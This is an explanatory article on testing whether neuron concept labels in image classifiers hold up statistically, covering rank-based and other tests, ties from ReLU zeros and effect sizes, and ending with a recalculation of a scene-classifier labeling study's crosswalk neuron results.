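# Testing whether a neuron's concept label is a coincidence by comparing its activations across groups of images

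## What it means to label a neuron and test the label

Researchers label neurons, the small components of an image-recognition network, to describe what happens inside it. A researcher looks at the images that give a neuron a high value and attaches a word or short phrase to the neuron, such as "crosswalk", "skyscraper" or "tree". The label is a claim about images in general, including images that nobody has yet put through the network. Such a claim can be wrong but look right by accident, and researchers use statistical tests to catch some of these cases.

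### Neurons and activations

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one of a fixed set of categories, such as "kitchen" or "street". Most current classifiers are neural networks, which do simple arithmetic in a series of layers. The picture enters as a grid of numbers, each layer computes new numbers from the ones it receives, and the last layer outputs one score per category. A neuron is a unit in one of these layers. It multiplies each incoming number by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and passes the sum through a fixed function. The result is the neuron's activation for that image.

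Training automatically adjusts the weights over many example pictures until the final scores are mostly right. Only the neurons in the last layer have a meaning by design, since each one stands for a category. Nobody decides that a hidden neuron in an earlier layer should stand for trees, for example, so researchers have to find out what it means, if it means anything.

The most common choice for the fixed function is ReLU, short for rectified linear unit, which leaves a positive sum as it is and replaces a negative one with zero. For example, a sum of 2.4 gives an activation of 2.4, while sums of −0.1 and −7 both give 0. If a neuron's sums are negative for most images, then most images have an activation of zero, and the activations can't be used to tell which of those images had sums closest to zero. This affects the choice of test, because many textbook methods assume values that spread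 out smoothly.

Many neurons in image networks are convolutional, meaning that the network applies the same weights at every position of the image, so each neuron produces a map of values. Researchers pool this map into a single number per image, usually by taking its average or its maximum. The choice can change which of two images has the higher activation. For example, a 7 by 7 map with a value of 9.8 at one position and zero everywhere else has a maximum of 9.8 and an average of 0.2. A map with 0.5 at every position has a lower maximum but a higher average. A small crosswalk in the corner of a photograph may therefore produce a high activation if researchers take the maximum and a low one if they take the average. ReLU outputs are never negative, so with ReLU both methods give zero only if every value in the map is zero.

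*Labeling Neural Representations with Inverse Recognition* (Bykov, Kopf and colleagues, 2023) defines a neuron, after pooling, as a function that assigns one number to each image. It defines a concept as a function that gives 1 if the image shows the concept and 0 if it does not. Labeling a neuron with a concept amounts to claiming that the neuron's number tends to be higher for images that show the concept. According to *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025), which frames the same requirement in terms of prediction, a good label lets a person tell which inputs cause a high activation and which do not.

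A neuron's label is a claim about which images activate it, and doesn't describe how the neuron contributes to the network's final answer. For example, a neuron can reliably activate on trees even if the network doesn't rely on it to recognise a forest.

### How researchers propose a label

The oldest way to label a neuron is to run a large collection of images through the network, sort them by how strongly they activate the neuron, and look at the top few. If the top ten all show crosswalks, the natural label is "crosswalk". Inspecting thousands of neurons by eye takes a long time, so researchers have automated this step, using increasingly large sets of candidate words.

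Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, used a segmentation model, a program that marks which parts of a picture belong to which object or material. They labeled each neuron with the concept, out of 1,825, whose marked regions overlapped most with the regions where the neuron's activation was in its top 1%. Oikarinen and Weng (2022), in *CLIP-Dissect*, used CLIP, a model trained to score how well a text matches an image, instead of marked regions. They labeled each neuron with the word, out of the 20,000 most common in English, whose match scores across images best followed the neuron's activations, giving the most weight to images that activated the neuron strongly.

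In *Understanding CNN Hidden Neuron Activations Using Structured Background Knowledge and Deductive Reasoning* (2023), Dalal, Sarker and colleagues used a still larger pool of about two million classes from Wikipedia's category system. For each neuron, they collected the images that produced at least 80% of its highest activation and those that produced at most 20%. A logic program then searched the classes for a description that fits the first group and excludes the second.

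All of these procedures return the best match, however poor it is, so a neuron that responds to nothing a person could name still gets a word unless the researcher sets a minimum quality. For this reason, Ji, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Select, Hypothesize and Verify*, treat the words they derive from a neuron's top 20 images as hypotheses to be checked on other images. They point out that any collection of images covers only part of the visual world, and that a label may reflect the peculiarities of the collection. If nearly all the crosswalks in a collection are in front of tall buildings, a researcher cannot tell from the neuron's top images whether it responds to crosswalks or to tall buildings.

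### Why a fitting word may be luck

If a neuron has no meaning, its top 20 images are in effect a random draw. Suppose each word in a vocabulary of 20,000 fits one image in ten, independently of the others. The average word then fits two of the 20 images, but about eight words will fit eight or more by luck alone. With two million candidates, about fourteen would fit at least half of the images. Broad words are even more likely to fit many images by chance. A word that fits half of all images, such as "outdoors", will fit 15 or more of the 20 about one time in fifty, so roughly four of 200 such words will look like good labels.

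These counts are only illustrative, because real words are not independent and most apply to fewer than one image in ten. But the more candidate words a researcher searches, the better the best one looks, whether or not the neuron responds to any of the concepts they name.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) retells a well-known case of the same mistake in neuroscience. In 2009 researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found spots in the salmon's brain whose signal seemed to predict the emotional content of the photographs. The analysis made many comparisons without correcting for their number, so some came out positive by chance. In neuron labeling, the many comparisons come from testing a neuron against each concept in the vocabulary.

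*Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) also warns that the few inputs that activate a neuron most may not be typical of how it behaves otherwise. Oikarinen and colleagues give a simple example of how a wrong label can go unnoticed. Suppose a neuron is shown pictures of two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo, and activates only on the dogs and the cat, so the right label is "pet". Someone who checks only the activating pictures will find an animal in each one and give the label "animal" a perfect score. Checking the other three pictures shows that "animal" is too broad, because the bear, the monkey and the flamingo are animals but don't activate the neuron. The label "dog" is too narrow, but someone who looked only at pictures of dogs would never notice, since all of them activate the neuron.

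### The basic test

The test for coincidence compares the neuron's activations on two groups of images. Target images are assumed to show the labelled concept, and non-target images are assumed not to. Both can come from a web search, a collection that people have already annotated, or an image generator. The assumption can be wrong for some images. For example, a web search for "crosswalk" will also return a few road signs.

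Both groups should consist of held-out images, meaning images that weren't used to choose the label. Otherwise the test is circular. If a program picked "crosswalk" because it fitted the 20 images with the highest activations, those images will show high activations for crosswalks, even for the meaningless neuron imagined above. A label that fitted by chance has no such advantage on new images.

The researcher runs both groups through the network, records one activation per image, and checks whether activations tend to be higher on the target images. The separation is how much higher they are. Some separation will nearly always appear, because two random groups of images almost never have exactly the same activations. The null hypothesis, which the data would have to rule out, is that the concept makes no difference and activations on target and non-target images come from the same distribution.

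The p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if the null hypothesis were true, so a small p-value means that chance alone would rarely produce so large a separation. By convention, many researchers reject the null hypothesis when the p-value is below 0.05, a threshold that about one meaningless label in twenty will pass. The p-value is not the probability that the label is a coincidence, which also depends on how plausible the label was to begin with and how many others the researcher tried before it.

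### How large is the difference?

An effect size measures how large a difference is, which is a separate question from whether the difference exists. A common effect size for neuron labels is the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen target image activates the neuron more than a randomly chosen non-target image, with ties counting half. AUC stands for "area under the curve". The curve plots the share of target images whose activation exceeds a threshold against the share of non-target images whose activation does, for every possible threshold. An AUC of 1 means that every target image activates the neuron more than every non-target image, 0.5 means no separation, and a value below 0.5 means that the neuron tends to respond more to images without the concept.

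Suppose a neuron's activations are 0, 2 and 5 on three target images, and 0, 0, 1 and 3 on four non-target images. Pairing each target image with each non-target image gives 3 × 4 = 12 pairs. Each pair scores 1 if the target image has the higher activation, ½ if the two are equal, and 0 otherwise.

| Target activation | against 0 | against 0 | against 1 | against 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
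| 0 | ½ | ½ | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |

The sums add up to 8, and 8 out of 12 is 0.67. The total of 8 is also the Mann–Whitney U statistic. The rule for ties matters because ReLU produces many exact zeros. The formula that Bykov and colleagues print counts only strict wins, which would give 7 out of 12, or 0.58. Under that formula, a neuron that outputs zero for every image would score 0, as though it separated the groups perfectly in the wrong direction, whereas it scores 0.5 if each tie counts as half a point.

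The AUC depends only on the order of the activations. If the highest activation among the target images were 50 instead of 5, the AUC would be the same.

The same seven images can be used to calculate a p-value. If the concept makes no difference, any three of the seven activations are equally likely to belong to the target images. Of the 35 ways to choose three, 10 give an AUC of 0.67 or more, so the p-value is 10/35, or about 0.29. This means that a separation at least this large would occur by chance more than a quarter of the time. If 300 target and 400 non-target images gave the same activations in the same proportions, the AUC would still be 0.67, but the p-value would be far below one in a million.

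A weak label can also have a very small p-value. With 10,000 images in each group, an AUC of 0.52 is enough for a p-value below one in a million, but the neuron activates more strongly on the target image in only 52 of 100 pairs. Few people would call that a crosswalk neuron. A p-value reported without an effect size is therefore little help in judging how good a label is.

A poor label can look confirmed in at least four ways:

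- After enough tries, whether over many words or many neurons, some label passes by chance, and a threshold meant for a single test does not prevent it.
- The comparison group may be badly chosen, as when the non-target images for "crosswalk" are all kitchens and bathrooms, so that any neuron that responds to outdoor scenes would pass.
- A confound, something that tends to appear together with the concept, may be what the neuron really responds to, such as the asphalt around a crosswalk.
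- The difference may be real but so weak that the neuron's activation says almost nothing about whether a given image shows the concept.

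## Which statistical test suits activation data

Statistical tests for comparing two groups of numbers differ in what they compare (averages, ranks or whole distributions) and in the assumptions that must hold for their p-values to be correct. Activations violate several of the usual assumptions, so the choice of test matters more for them than for, say, people's heights.

### What activations look like

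*A Case Study on Concept Induction for Neuron-Level Interpretability in CNN* (Sen Sarma, Akkamahadevi and Hitzler, 2026) reports median and average activations for 32 labelled neurons in a scene classifier. Its percentages imply 20 target images and 1,260 non-target images per neuron. For 13 of the 32 neurons, the median activation on non-target images is zero, so at least half of those images don't activate the neuron. For all 32, the non-target average is higher than the median, because most images give low values and a few give high ones. For example, one of the neurons labelled "snowy mountain" has a non-target median of 0.23 and an average of 1.22. A histogram of such data has a spike at zero and a long tail to the right.

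The two groups also tend to differ in spread. If a neuron outputs zero for most non-target images and anything from 0 to 10 for target images, the target values are more scattered as well as higher. The groups are often very unequal in size too, since most images don't show a given concept. Bykov and colleagues use 50,000 images in 1,000 classes, so testing one class means comparing 50 images with 49,950.

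Student's t-test, the best-known test for comparing two groups, assumes that the data are normally distributed and that both groups have equal spread. Activations meet neither assumption. A rank-based test doesn't require a normal distribution, but it still partly relies on equal spread.

### The Mann–Whitney U test, step by step

Frank Wilcoxon published the rank-sum test in 1945. Two years later, Henry Mann and Donald Whitney published an equivalent version and showed that its test statistic is approximately normally distributed even for quite small samples, according to *How Frank Wilcoxon helped statisticians walk the non parametric path* in Significance.

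Take the seven images from the earlier example, with activations of 0, 2 and 5 on the target images and 0, 0, 1 and 3 on the non-target images. The researcher puts all seven in order and numbers them from the lowest. The three zeros occupy ranks 1, 2 and 3, so each gets the average of these, which is 2. The activations 1, 2, 3 and 5 get ranks 4, 5, 6 and 7. The target images therefore have ranks 2, 5 and 7, which add up to 14. Three images always have ranks that add up to at least 1 + 2 + 3 = 6, and U is the excess over this minimum, here 14 − 6 = 8. In general,

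U = R₁ − n₁(n₁ + 1)/2,

where n₁ is the number of target images and R₁ is the sum of their ranks. This is the same 8 that came from comparing the images pair by pair. Dividing it by the number of pairs gives the AUC, U/(n₁·n₂) = 8/12 = 0.67, where n₂ is the number of non-target images.

To turn this into a p-value, the researcher needs to know how far the AUC strays from 0.5 by chance. If the concept makes no difference and there are no ties, the standard error of the AUC, meaning the typical size of a chance deviation, is

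√((n₁ + n₂ + 1)/(12·n₁·n₂)).

The formula is easiest to understand for a very large comparison group. Each target image has a position among the non-target images, from 0 (below all of them) to 1 (above all of them), and the AUC is the average of these positions. If the concept makes no difference, every position is equally likely, so the variance is 1/12 for one image's position and 1/(12·n₁) for the average over n₁ images. A limited comparison group of n₂ images adds about 1/(12·n₂) to the variance.

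The z-score is the AUC minus 0.5, divided by the standard error. By chance alone, it is above 1.96 or below −1.96 about one time in twenty. McGee (2018), in *Case for omitting tied observations*, cites a study that found this normal approximation accurate with as few as five values per group, though that study did not consider ties. For the seven images, the z-score is 0.167/0.236 = 0.71, and the chance of a z-score at least that high is 0.24, compared with 0.29 from the exact count of arrangements. The Python library SciPy corrects the standard error for ties. It also moves U half a point towards its expected value, because U goes up in steps while the normal curve is smooth. With both adjustments, the approximation also gives 0.29.

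These p-values are one-sided, so they count only results in which the target images have higher activations. A two-sided p-value also counts equally large deviations in the other direction, which roughly doubles it. A one-sided test is the natural choice because a label predicts higher activations on the target images, but the researcher must choose it before looking at the data. A two-sided test used alone would also pass a neuron that responds less to crosswalks than to other things. Sen Sarma and colleagues require a two-sided p-value below 0.05 and a z-score with the right sign. This is equivalent to a one-sided test at 0.025, which about one in forty meaningless labels would pass.

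A published p-value is hard to interpret if the researcher doesn't say which version it is. In SciPy 1.5.1, for example, the default p-value was half the two-sided one.

### Which hypothesis the test is about

Fay and Proschan (2010), in *Wilcoxon-Mann-Whitney or t-test?*, point out that the same calculation and p-value can go with several sets of assumptions, each of which gives the p-value a different meaning. Karch (2021), in *Psychologists should use Brunner-Munzel's instead of Mann-Whitney's U test*, lists three null hypotheses that people attach to the Mann–Whitney test: the two distributions are identical, their medians are equal, or neither group tends to have higher values, which is the same as an AUC of 0.5.

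The p-value is correct without further assumptions only when the null hypothesis is that both groups of images have identical activation distributions. The standard error above assumes that every way of dividing the images into two groups is equally likely, which holds if the concept has no effect on the activations. But the test is poor at detecting differences that leave the AUC at 0.5, however many images the researcher adds. Grendár (2025), in *Wilcoxon-Mann-Whitney Test of No Group Discrimination*, therefore argues that textbooks state the null hypothesis too broadly and that it should be an AUC of 0.5.

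Grendár shows why the distinction matters by simulating two groups of 1,000 values, drawn from bell curves with the same centre but standard deviations of 0.1 and 3. Over 10,000 repetitions, the AUC averages 0.50, which is correct because neither group tends to be higher. The AUC's standard deviation is 0.0155, but the usual formula gives 0.0129. A two-sided test at 0.05 that uses this formula would therefore wrongly report a difference about 10% of the time.

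Karch finds a false positive rate of about 9% in a milder case, with variances of 1 and 4 and one group twice as large as the other, and more data doesn't lower it. According to Grendár's variance formula, the rate is this high when the smaller group has the wider spread. If the larger group has it, the rate falls to about 3%. Neuron tests usually resemble the first case, with a few target images whose activations are scattered and many non-target images with activations near zero. In the most extreme case, half of the target images rank above every non-target image and half rank below. With 20 target images and 1,260 others, such a neuron would pass the test about a quarter of the time even if its true AUC were 0.5.

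Textbooks often describe the Wilcoxon–Mann–Whitney test as a comparison of medians, which fits activation data especially badly. Suppose that 45% of target images and 10% of non-target images activate a neuron, and that the activations above zero have the same distribution in both groups. Both medians are zero, but the AUC is 0.675, and with enough images the test will almost always detect the difference. Divine and colleagues (2018), in *The Wilcoxon–Mann–Whitney Procedure Fails as a Test of Medians*, collect real and constructed examples of such cases and recommend reporting the AUC instead of the medians.

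The Mann–Whitney test can give a significant result even when two groups have the same average. Fagerland (2012), in *t-tests, non-parametric tests, and large studies*, simulates pairs of skewed distributions with the same median and average but standard deviations that differ by 10%. With 1,000 values per group, the test gives a p-value below 0.05 in 99% of repetitions for one family of distributions (true AUC 0.56) and in 28% for another (true AUC 0.52). Fagerland considers these results correct but not what medical researchers usually need, which is a comparison of averages. This is less of a problem for neuron labels, because a label means that the neuron tends to activate more on images of the concept than on other images, which is exactly what the AUC measures.

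### Correcting for ties

The zeros tie with one another, and the standard error formula doesn't account for ties. If two images both have an activation of zero, U is the same whichever of them is the target image. The AUC therefore varies less by chance, and the uncorrected standard error is too large.

The correction replaces n₁ + n₂ + 1 in the formula with

n₁ + n₂ + 1 − Σ(t³ − t)/(N(N − 1)),

where N is the total number of images, t is the number of images that share a given activation, and the sum runs over all the values that occur. An activation that occurs only once adds nothing, since 1³ − 1 = 0.

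For example, one neuron in the table by Sen Sarma and colleagues is labeled "snow, mountain" and activates on 70% of the target images and 39.68% of the non-target images. If "activates" means a value above zero, which fits the reported medians, then 6 of the 20 target images and 760 of the 1,260 non-target images are tied at zero, a total of 766 out of 1,280. The reported z-score is −3.04, which is negative only because of the order of subtraction.

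Without a correction, the standard error is √(1,281/302,400) = 0.0651, so a z-score of 3.04 corresponds to an AUC of about 0.70. The correction divides 766³ − 766 = 449,454,330 by 1,280 × 1,279, which gives 274.5. Subtracting this from 1,281 leaves 1,006.5, which reduces the standard error to 0.0577 and changes the z-score to −3.43.

The table prints a z-score of −3.04, which corresponds to a two-sided p-value of 0.0024. The p-value printed next to it is 0.00061, which corresponds to −3.43, the z-score after correcting for ties. The row for a neuron labelled "plant" has the same mismatch. Its z-score of −1.44 corresponds to a p-value of 0.15, but the printed p-value is 0.128. Perhaps the p-values came from a software package and the z-scores from the textbook formula. The mismatch doesn't change the verdict in either row, but anyone who recalculates the p-values from the z-scores will get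 the wrong numbers.

The error grows with the number of zeros. If 99% of all images have an activation of zero, the uncorrected standard error is almost six times too large, and a test that uses it could miss a good label.

McGee recommends leaving out tied observations instead. In McGee's simulations, with 3 to 20 values per group and up to half of them tied, this kept the false positive rate closer to 5% than giving tied values their average rank did. But the simulations spread the ties evenly over both groups. A neuron's zeros are spread unevenly whenever the label is at all accurate, because the concept makes a zero less likely. For the "snow, mountain" neuron, omitting the zeros would discard 766 of the 1,280 images, and the test would ignore that the neuron activates on 70% of one group and 40% of the other.

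### More images, smaller p-values

The standard error shrinks as the number of images grows, so any AUC other than 0.5 eventually becomes significant. The table shows how the p-value falls for an AUC of 0.55, with groups of equal size and no ties.

| Images in each group | Standard error | z-score | Two-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.092 | 0.54 | 0.59 |
| 100 | 0.041 | 1.22 | 0.22 |
| 300 | 0.024 | 2.12 | 0.034 |
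| 1,000 | 0.013 | 3.87 | 0.0001 |
| 5,000 | 0.006 | 8.66 | below 10⁻¹⁷ |

Someone comparing two neurons by p-value could easily prefer one with an AUC of 0.55, tested on 5,000 images per group, to one with a much higher AUC, tested on 20 per group.

When the groups are unequal, the size of the smaller one limits the precision of the AUC. With 20 target images, raising the number of non-target images from 1,260 to a million only lowers the standard error from 0.0651 to 0.0645. An AUC of 0.55 therefore can't give a p-value below about 0.44, however many non-target images the researcher adds. Without ties, a label tested on 20 target images needs an AUC of about 0.63 to pass a two-sided test at 0.05, while 0.511 is enough with 5,000 images in each group. Weak labels fail the smaller test only because it has too little power to detect them, and some moderately good labels fail too.

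### Comparing averages with Welch's t-test

Welch's t-test divides the difference between the two groups' averages by √(s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂), where s₁ and s₂ are the groups' standard deviations and n₁ and n₂ are their sizes. The groups don't need to have equal spread, because the formula uses a separate standard deviation for each. The test's false-positive rate stayed close to 5% in all of Fagerland's simulations, even for heavily skewed data.

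A test that compares means is the right choice if the average activation matters. The next layer computes weighted sums of activations, so multiplying the difference in a neuron's average activation by its weight gives the average difference the concept makes to a sum through that neuron. This difference can't be calculated from an AUC.

Welch's test has two drawbacks for checking labels. It needs enough images to offset the long tail of the activations. Fagerland considers 200 observations enough even for heavily skewed data, but many neuron tests have far fewer target images. A single extreme image can also strongly affect both the average and the standard deviation. If the highest target activation among the seven images were 50 instead of 5, the difference between the averages would rise from 1.3 to 16.3, but the t statistic would rise only from 0.8 to 1.0 because the same image inflates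 the standard deviation.

The result of Welch's test also depends on the scale of measurement. Karch gives an example with 10,000 patients per group and four levels of improvement, coded 1 to 4. Welch's test finds no difference at all, but recoding the lowest level as 0 lowers the p-value to 0.005. Taking the square root or logarithm of activations can change the outcome in the same way. The Mann–Whitney test gives the same result on any scale that keeps the values in the same order.

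### Allowing for unequal spread

The Brunner–Munzel test uses the same AUC as the Mann–Whitney test but estimates the standard error from the data, without assuming identical distributions. Each target image gets a score equal to the share of non-target images with lower activations, counting ties as half. For the three target images among the seven, these shares are 0.25, 0.75 and 1. Each non-target image is scored against the target images in the same way. The variance of the AUC is found by dividing the variance of each group's shares by the number of images in that group, then adding the two results. The standard error is 0.25 in this example, compared with 0.236 from the Mann–Whitney formula for data without ties.

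In Karch's simulations, the false-positive rate of the Brunner–Munzel test never exceeded 6%, while that of the Mann–Whitney test ranged from 3.2% to 10.2% even at the largest sample size. Karch concludes that psychologists should use Brunner–Munzel by default, except when the data are skewed and the groups unequal. In that case, the Mann–Whitney test was somewhat better at detecting real differences, by up to about 10 percentage points. Activation data are nearly always skewed, and the groups are often unequal, so switching to Brunner–Munzel can make real differences harder to detect. The Brunner–Munzel test also breaks down if every target image activates the neuron more strongly than every non-target image, because the estimated standard error is then zero.

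The choice of test hardly matters when the result is clear. A Mann–Whitney p-value of 0.00001 is unlikely to result from unequal spread. The Brunner–Munzel test is most useful when the p-value is near the threshold, where a false-positive rate of 9% instead of 5% could change the conclusion.

### Shuffling the labels

A permutation test needs no formula for the standard error. The researcher shuffles which images count as target images, recalculates the AUC, and repeats this many times. The p-value is the share of shuffles with an AUC at least as high as the real one, counting the real arrangement as one of the shuffles. The earlier example, which counted all 35 arrangements, was a complete permutation test. With 100 images per group there are more than 9 × 10⁵⁸ arrangements, as Karch notes, so researchers draw a random sample of them. With 9,999 shuffles the smallest possible p-value is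 0.0001, which may be too large if the researcher tests many labels and needs a stricter threshold.

Shuffling the images between groups handles ties automatically and works for any measure, including the difference in averages or the share of images above some threshold. It is a good choice for very small groups and for measures without a standard formula. But it doesn't solve the problem of unequal spread, because it also treats every division of the images as equally likely. Karch's remedy is to calculate the Brunner–Munzel statistic after each shuffle instead of the plain AUC.

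These methods all assume that the images are independent. If a web search returns the same crosswalk photograph five times, the test counts it as five independent observations. Researchers can remove near-duplicates or keep related images together when shuffling.

### Differences in shape, share and size

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test tests for any difference between two distributions. For every possible threshold, it compares the share of each group at or below the threshold, and its statistic is the largest gap between the two shares. For the "snow, mountain" neuron, the gap is already 0.30 at a threshold of zero, since 30% of target images and 60% of non-target images have an activation of zero. *How do my distributions differ?* (2026) explains that the null hypothesis is that the two distributions are the same, whereas the Mann–Whitney test tests whether one group tends to have higher values.

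The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test is suitable for checking whether two sets of images are interchangeable, such as photographs of crosswalks from two different websites. It is less suitable for confirming a label, because a neuron can pass when its activations on target images are more scattered but not higher. Activations with a spike at zero also produce many ties, which make the standard p-values too large, so a permutation version of the test is safer for such data.

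In a two-part analysis, the researcher first compares the share of images in each group with an activation above zero, then compares the size of the activations among those images. For the "snow, mountain" neuron, 14 of 20 target images and 500 of 1,260 non-target images are active, and a standard test for two proportions gives a p-value of about 0.006. Among active images, the average activation is 2.5 for target images and 1.7 for non-target images, calculated by dividing each group's overall average by its share of active images. The z-score implies an AUC of 0.67 among active images, with a p-value of about 0.03. The neuron therefore activates more often on images of its concept, and there is weaker evidence that it also activates more strongly.

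For other neurons the two parts may disagree. One neuron might activate on nearly every outdoor photograph, but more strongly on those with snow. Another might activate rarely and almost only on snow, but no more strongly on snow than on the few other images that activate it. Both might have an AUC of 0.7. The two-part analysis is the right choice if the researcher wants to tell such neurons apart, though it requires two tests instead of one.

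### Intervals for the AUC

A confidence interval gives the range of AUC values compatible with the data, so it shows both the size of the separation and its uncertainty. It can be calculated with the standard error from the Brunner–Munzel test or with the bootstrap, but not with the Mann–Whitney standard error, which is valid only if the concept makes no difference. To bootstrap the AUC, the researcher draws 20 images at random from the 20 target images, allowing repeats, does the same with the non-target images, and calculates the AUC. After a few thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the results form the interval.

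For the "snow, mountain" neuron, a standard approximation gives an interval of roughly 0.57 to 0.83. The separation could be anything from slight to strong, despite the p-value of 0.0006, because there are only 20 target images.

Karch advises caution with small samples and with AUCs close to 0 or 1. If every target image in the sample activates the neuron more than every non-target image does, the same is true in every bootstrap sample, and the interval runs from 1 to 1. That would suggest complete certainty even if there were only five target images.

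### Paired images

Sometimes each target image has a partner, such as the same street with the crosswalk edited out. The Wilcoxon signed-rank test suits these pairs because it uses the difference in activation within each pair, which removes much of the variation between streets. The Mann–Whitney test ignores the pairing and so wastes information.

Suppose the differences for five pairs are 4, 3, 1, −2 and 0. The usual procedure drops the zero and ranks the rest by size, ignoring the sign, so 1, −2, 3 and 4 get ranks 1 to 4. The ranks of the positive differences add up to 8, and the negative difference has rank 2. If the edit makes no difference, each rank is equally likely to belong to a positive or a negative difference. Of the 16 possible combinations of signs, 3 give a positive sum of 8 or more, so the one-sided p-value is 3/16, or 0.19. The rank-biserial correlation, an effect size for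 paired data, is the difference between the two rank sums divided by their total, here (8 − 2)/10 = 0.6. It ranges from −1 to 1, where 0 means no tendency either way.

Sen Sarma, Hitzler and Vasserman (2026), in *Do CNNs Internally Represent Real and Fake Images Differently?*, use this test to compare photographs with generated versions of the same scenes. In some comparisons they first remove every pair in which either activation is zero, because ReLU would otherwise create many ties. This restricts the result to neurons that are active on both images. In a test of a concept label, the same filter would remove the most informative pairs, where removing the crosswalk from the image reduces the activation to zero. Only pairs with two zeros give no information about the direction of the effect, and the signed-rank test already drops those.

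## Sixty-four neurons in a scene classifier, tested with web images

One group of researchers has applied the whole procedure, from proposing labels to testing them, to the neurons in one layer of a scene classifier. Dalal and colleagues first described the work in the 2023 preprint in which they searched two million Wikipedia classes for labels. Dalal, Rayan and colleagues added labels from two other methods in *On the Value of Labeled Data and Symbolic Methods* (2024), then combined these results with later work in a journal article, *Toward a Neurosymbolic Understanding of Hidden Neuron Activations* (2026). Some of the printed numbers can't be right, but the tables are detailed enough to recalculate most of the results.

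### The network and its labels

The researchers trained a ResNet50V2, a standard convolutional network, to sort photographs into ten scene classes: bathroom, bedroom, building facade, conference room, dining room, highway, kitchen, living room, skyscraper and street. The photographs came from ADE20K, a collection of more than 27,000 images annotated with the objects in each one. The network classified 86% of the validation images correctly, while the five other designs the researchers tried reached between 27% and 54%.

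The labels describe neurons in a 64-neuron dense layer near the output. Each neuron gives a single number per image, so there is no activation map to pool. To find labels, the researchers ran 1,370 ADE20K images through the network and recorded each neuron's highest activation on any image. Fourteen neurons never activated, which left 50 to label.

Neuron 1, the main example in all three papers, has a peak activation of 10.90. Its positive set contains images with activations of at least 8.72 (80% of the peak), and its negative set contains those with activations of at most 2.18 (20%). A logic program searched for a description that separates the two sets, a process the researchers call concept induction. The program used the objects listed in each image's annotations and matched their names to classes in the Wikipedia hierarchy. For neuron 1, it returned "cross_walk".

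A perfect description rarely exists, so the program ranks candidates by coverage, which is the number of positive images that fit the description plus the number of negative images that don't, divided by the total. The best label for each of the 50 neurons has a coverage of at least 0.96, and "cross_walk" has 0.994. Coverage can be high even for a useless description because the positive sets are smaller than the negative ones. If 99% of the images are negative, a description that fits no image has a coverage of 0.99. High coverage also doesn't guarantee that a label will work on new images. The label "paper_towels, jar" for neuron 60 has a coverage of 0.999, yet none of the 87 new images for that label activated the neuron.

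### Confirming a label before testing it

The researchers next searched Google Images for each label and downloaded the first results, usually 100 to 250 images. They grouped the images by search query alone, so a neuron's target images are those found under its label, and its non-target images are those found under the other labels.

They used 80% of the images to decide which labels were worth testing and held out the other 20% for the Mann–Whitney test. A label was confirmed if at least 80% of its target images in the larger part activated the neuron. For "cross_walk", they used 186 of the 233 images at this stage, and 165 of those (88.7%) activated neuron 1, so the label was confirmed. Twenty of the 50 labels were confirmed and went on to the test.

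This rule doesn't use the non-target images, so it can keep a worse label and drop a better one. It confirmed "building" for neuron 0 because 89% of target images activated the neuron, but 72% of non-target images did too. It rejected "fire_escape" for neuron 23 because only 61% of target images activated the neuron, even though just 18% of non-target images did. If we count only whether each image activates the neuron, the AUC is 0.5 plus half the difference between the two shares, which gives 0.58 for "building" and 0.71 for "fire_escape".

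### What counts as active

According to the preprint, an image activates a neuron if it produces at least 80% of the neuron's peak activation, a threshold of 8.72 for neuron 1. The results rule out this threshold. In the held-out images, 43 of the 47 target images are counted as activating neuron 1. If all 43 had activations of at least 8.72, the average over the 47 images would be at least 8.0, but the table gives 4.17.

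In a separate table in the 2026 article, Dalal and colleagues list the share of images above several activation thresholds. For many neurons, the percentages above zero are identical to those that the earlier table describes as "above 80%", so the earlier table probably counts any activation above zero. For the crosswalk neuron, only 0.5% of non-target images exceed even 60% of the peak, so the earlier table's 28.9% can't be the share above 80%. "Active" must therefore mean any activation above zero, and the rest of this section uses the word that way.

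A confirmed label is therefore a much weaker finding than the papers suggest. For example, neuron 43 activates on 85% of its non-target images, so it would pass the 80% rule with almost any label.

### What the held-out images protect against

The labels came from ADE20K photographs, so the web images played no part in choosing them. The held-out web images guard against a second selection at the confirmation stage. Suppose a neuron activates on 77% of all images of a concept. In a sample of 150 images, it will reach 80% by luck about one time in five. Testing it on the same 150 images would then reuse a sample that passed because it was unusually favourable.

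In the 2024 comparison, which used the same procedure, two labels did worse on held-out images. "Bathroom" barely passed, with neuron 33 active for 80.7% of target images, but the share fell to 71.1% among its 38 held-out images. For "Living Room", the label for neuron 14, the share fell from 82.3% to 78.0%. Labels that barely pass are the most likely to have passed by luck, though with only about 40 held-out images each, these drops could also be due to chance.

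Holding images out doesn't help with problems that affect both parts of the split equally. If a search for some object returns mostly drawings, or product photographs on a white background, both parts will consist mostly of such images. Copies of the same photograph from different websites can also end up in both parts.

### The crosswalk neuron

Of the 47 held-out target images for "cross_walk", 91.5% activate neuron 1, compared with 28.9% of the non-target images. The average activation is 4.17 for target images and 0.67 for non-target images, and the medians are 4.13 and 0. The Mann–Whitney test gives a z-score of −8.92, which means a difference this large would almost never occur by chance. The minus sign again reflects only the order of subtraction.

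The papers don't report an AUC, but it follows from the z-score and the number of images. The 20 labels have 713 held-out images in total, so by the researchers' description there are 713 − 47 = 666 non-target images. The standard error without a correction for ties is

√(714/(12 × 47 × 666)) = 0.0436.

Multiplying this by 8.92 gives 0.389, so the AUC is about 0.89. No whole number of images out of 666 gives the reported 28.94%, so the comparison group may have had a different size. With any larger group, the AUC would still be about 0.88.

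This conversion is only correct if the researchers didn't correct the z-score for ties; with the correction, the same z-score would mean an AUC of 0.83. The table's figures for neuron 41 show that they didn't. This neuron, labeled "open_fireplace, coffee_table", is active on 80.65% of target images and 15.11% of the others. If each target image is paired with each of the others, only the target image activates the neuron in 68.5% of pairs, which count fully toward the AUC. Neither image activates it in another 16.4%, which count half. The AUC is therefore at least 0.767. The neuron's z-score of −7.15 would mean an AUC of 0.754 with a correction for ties, which is below that minimum, and 0.88 without one.

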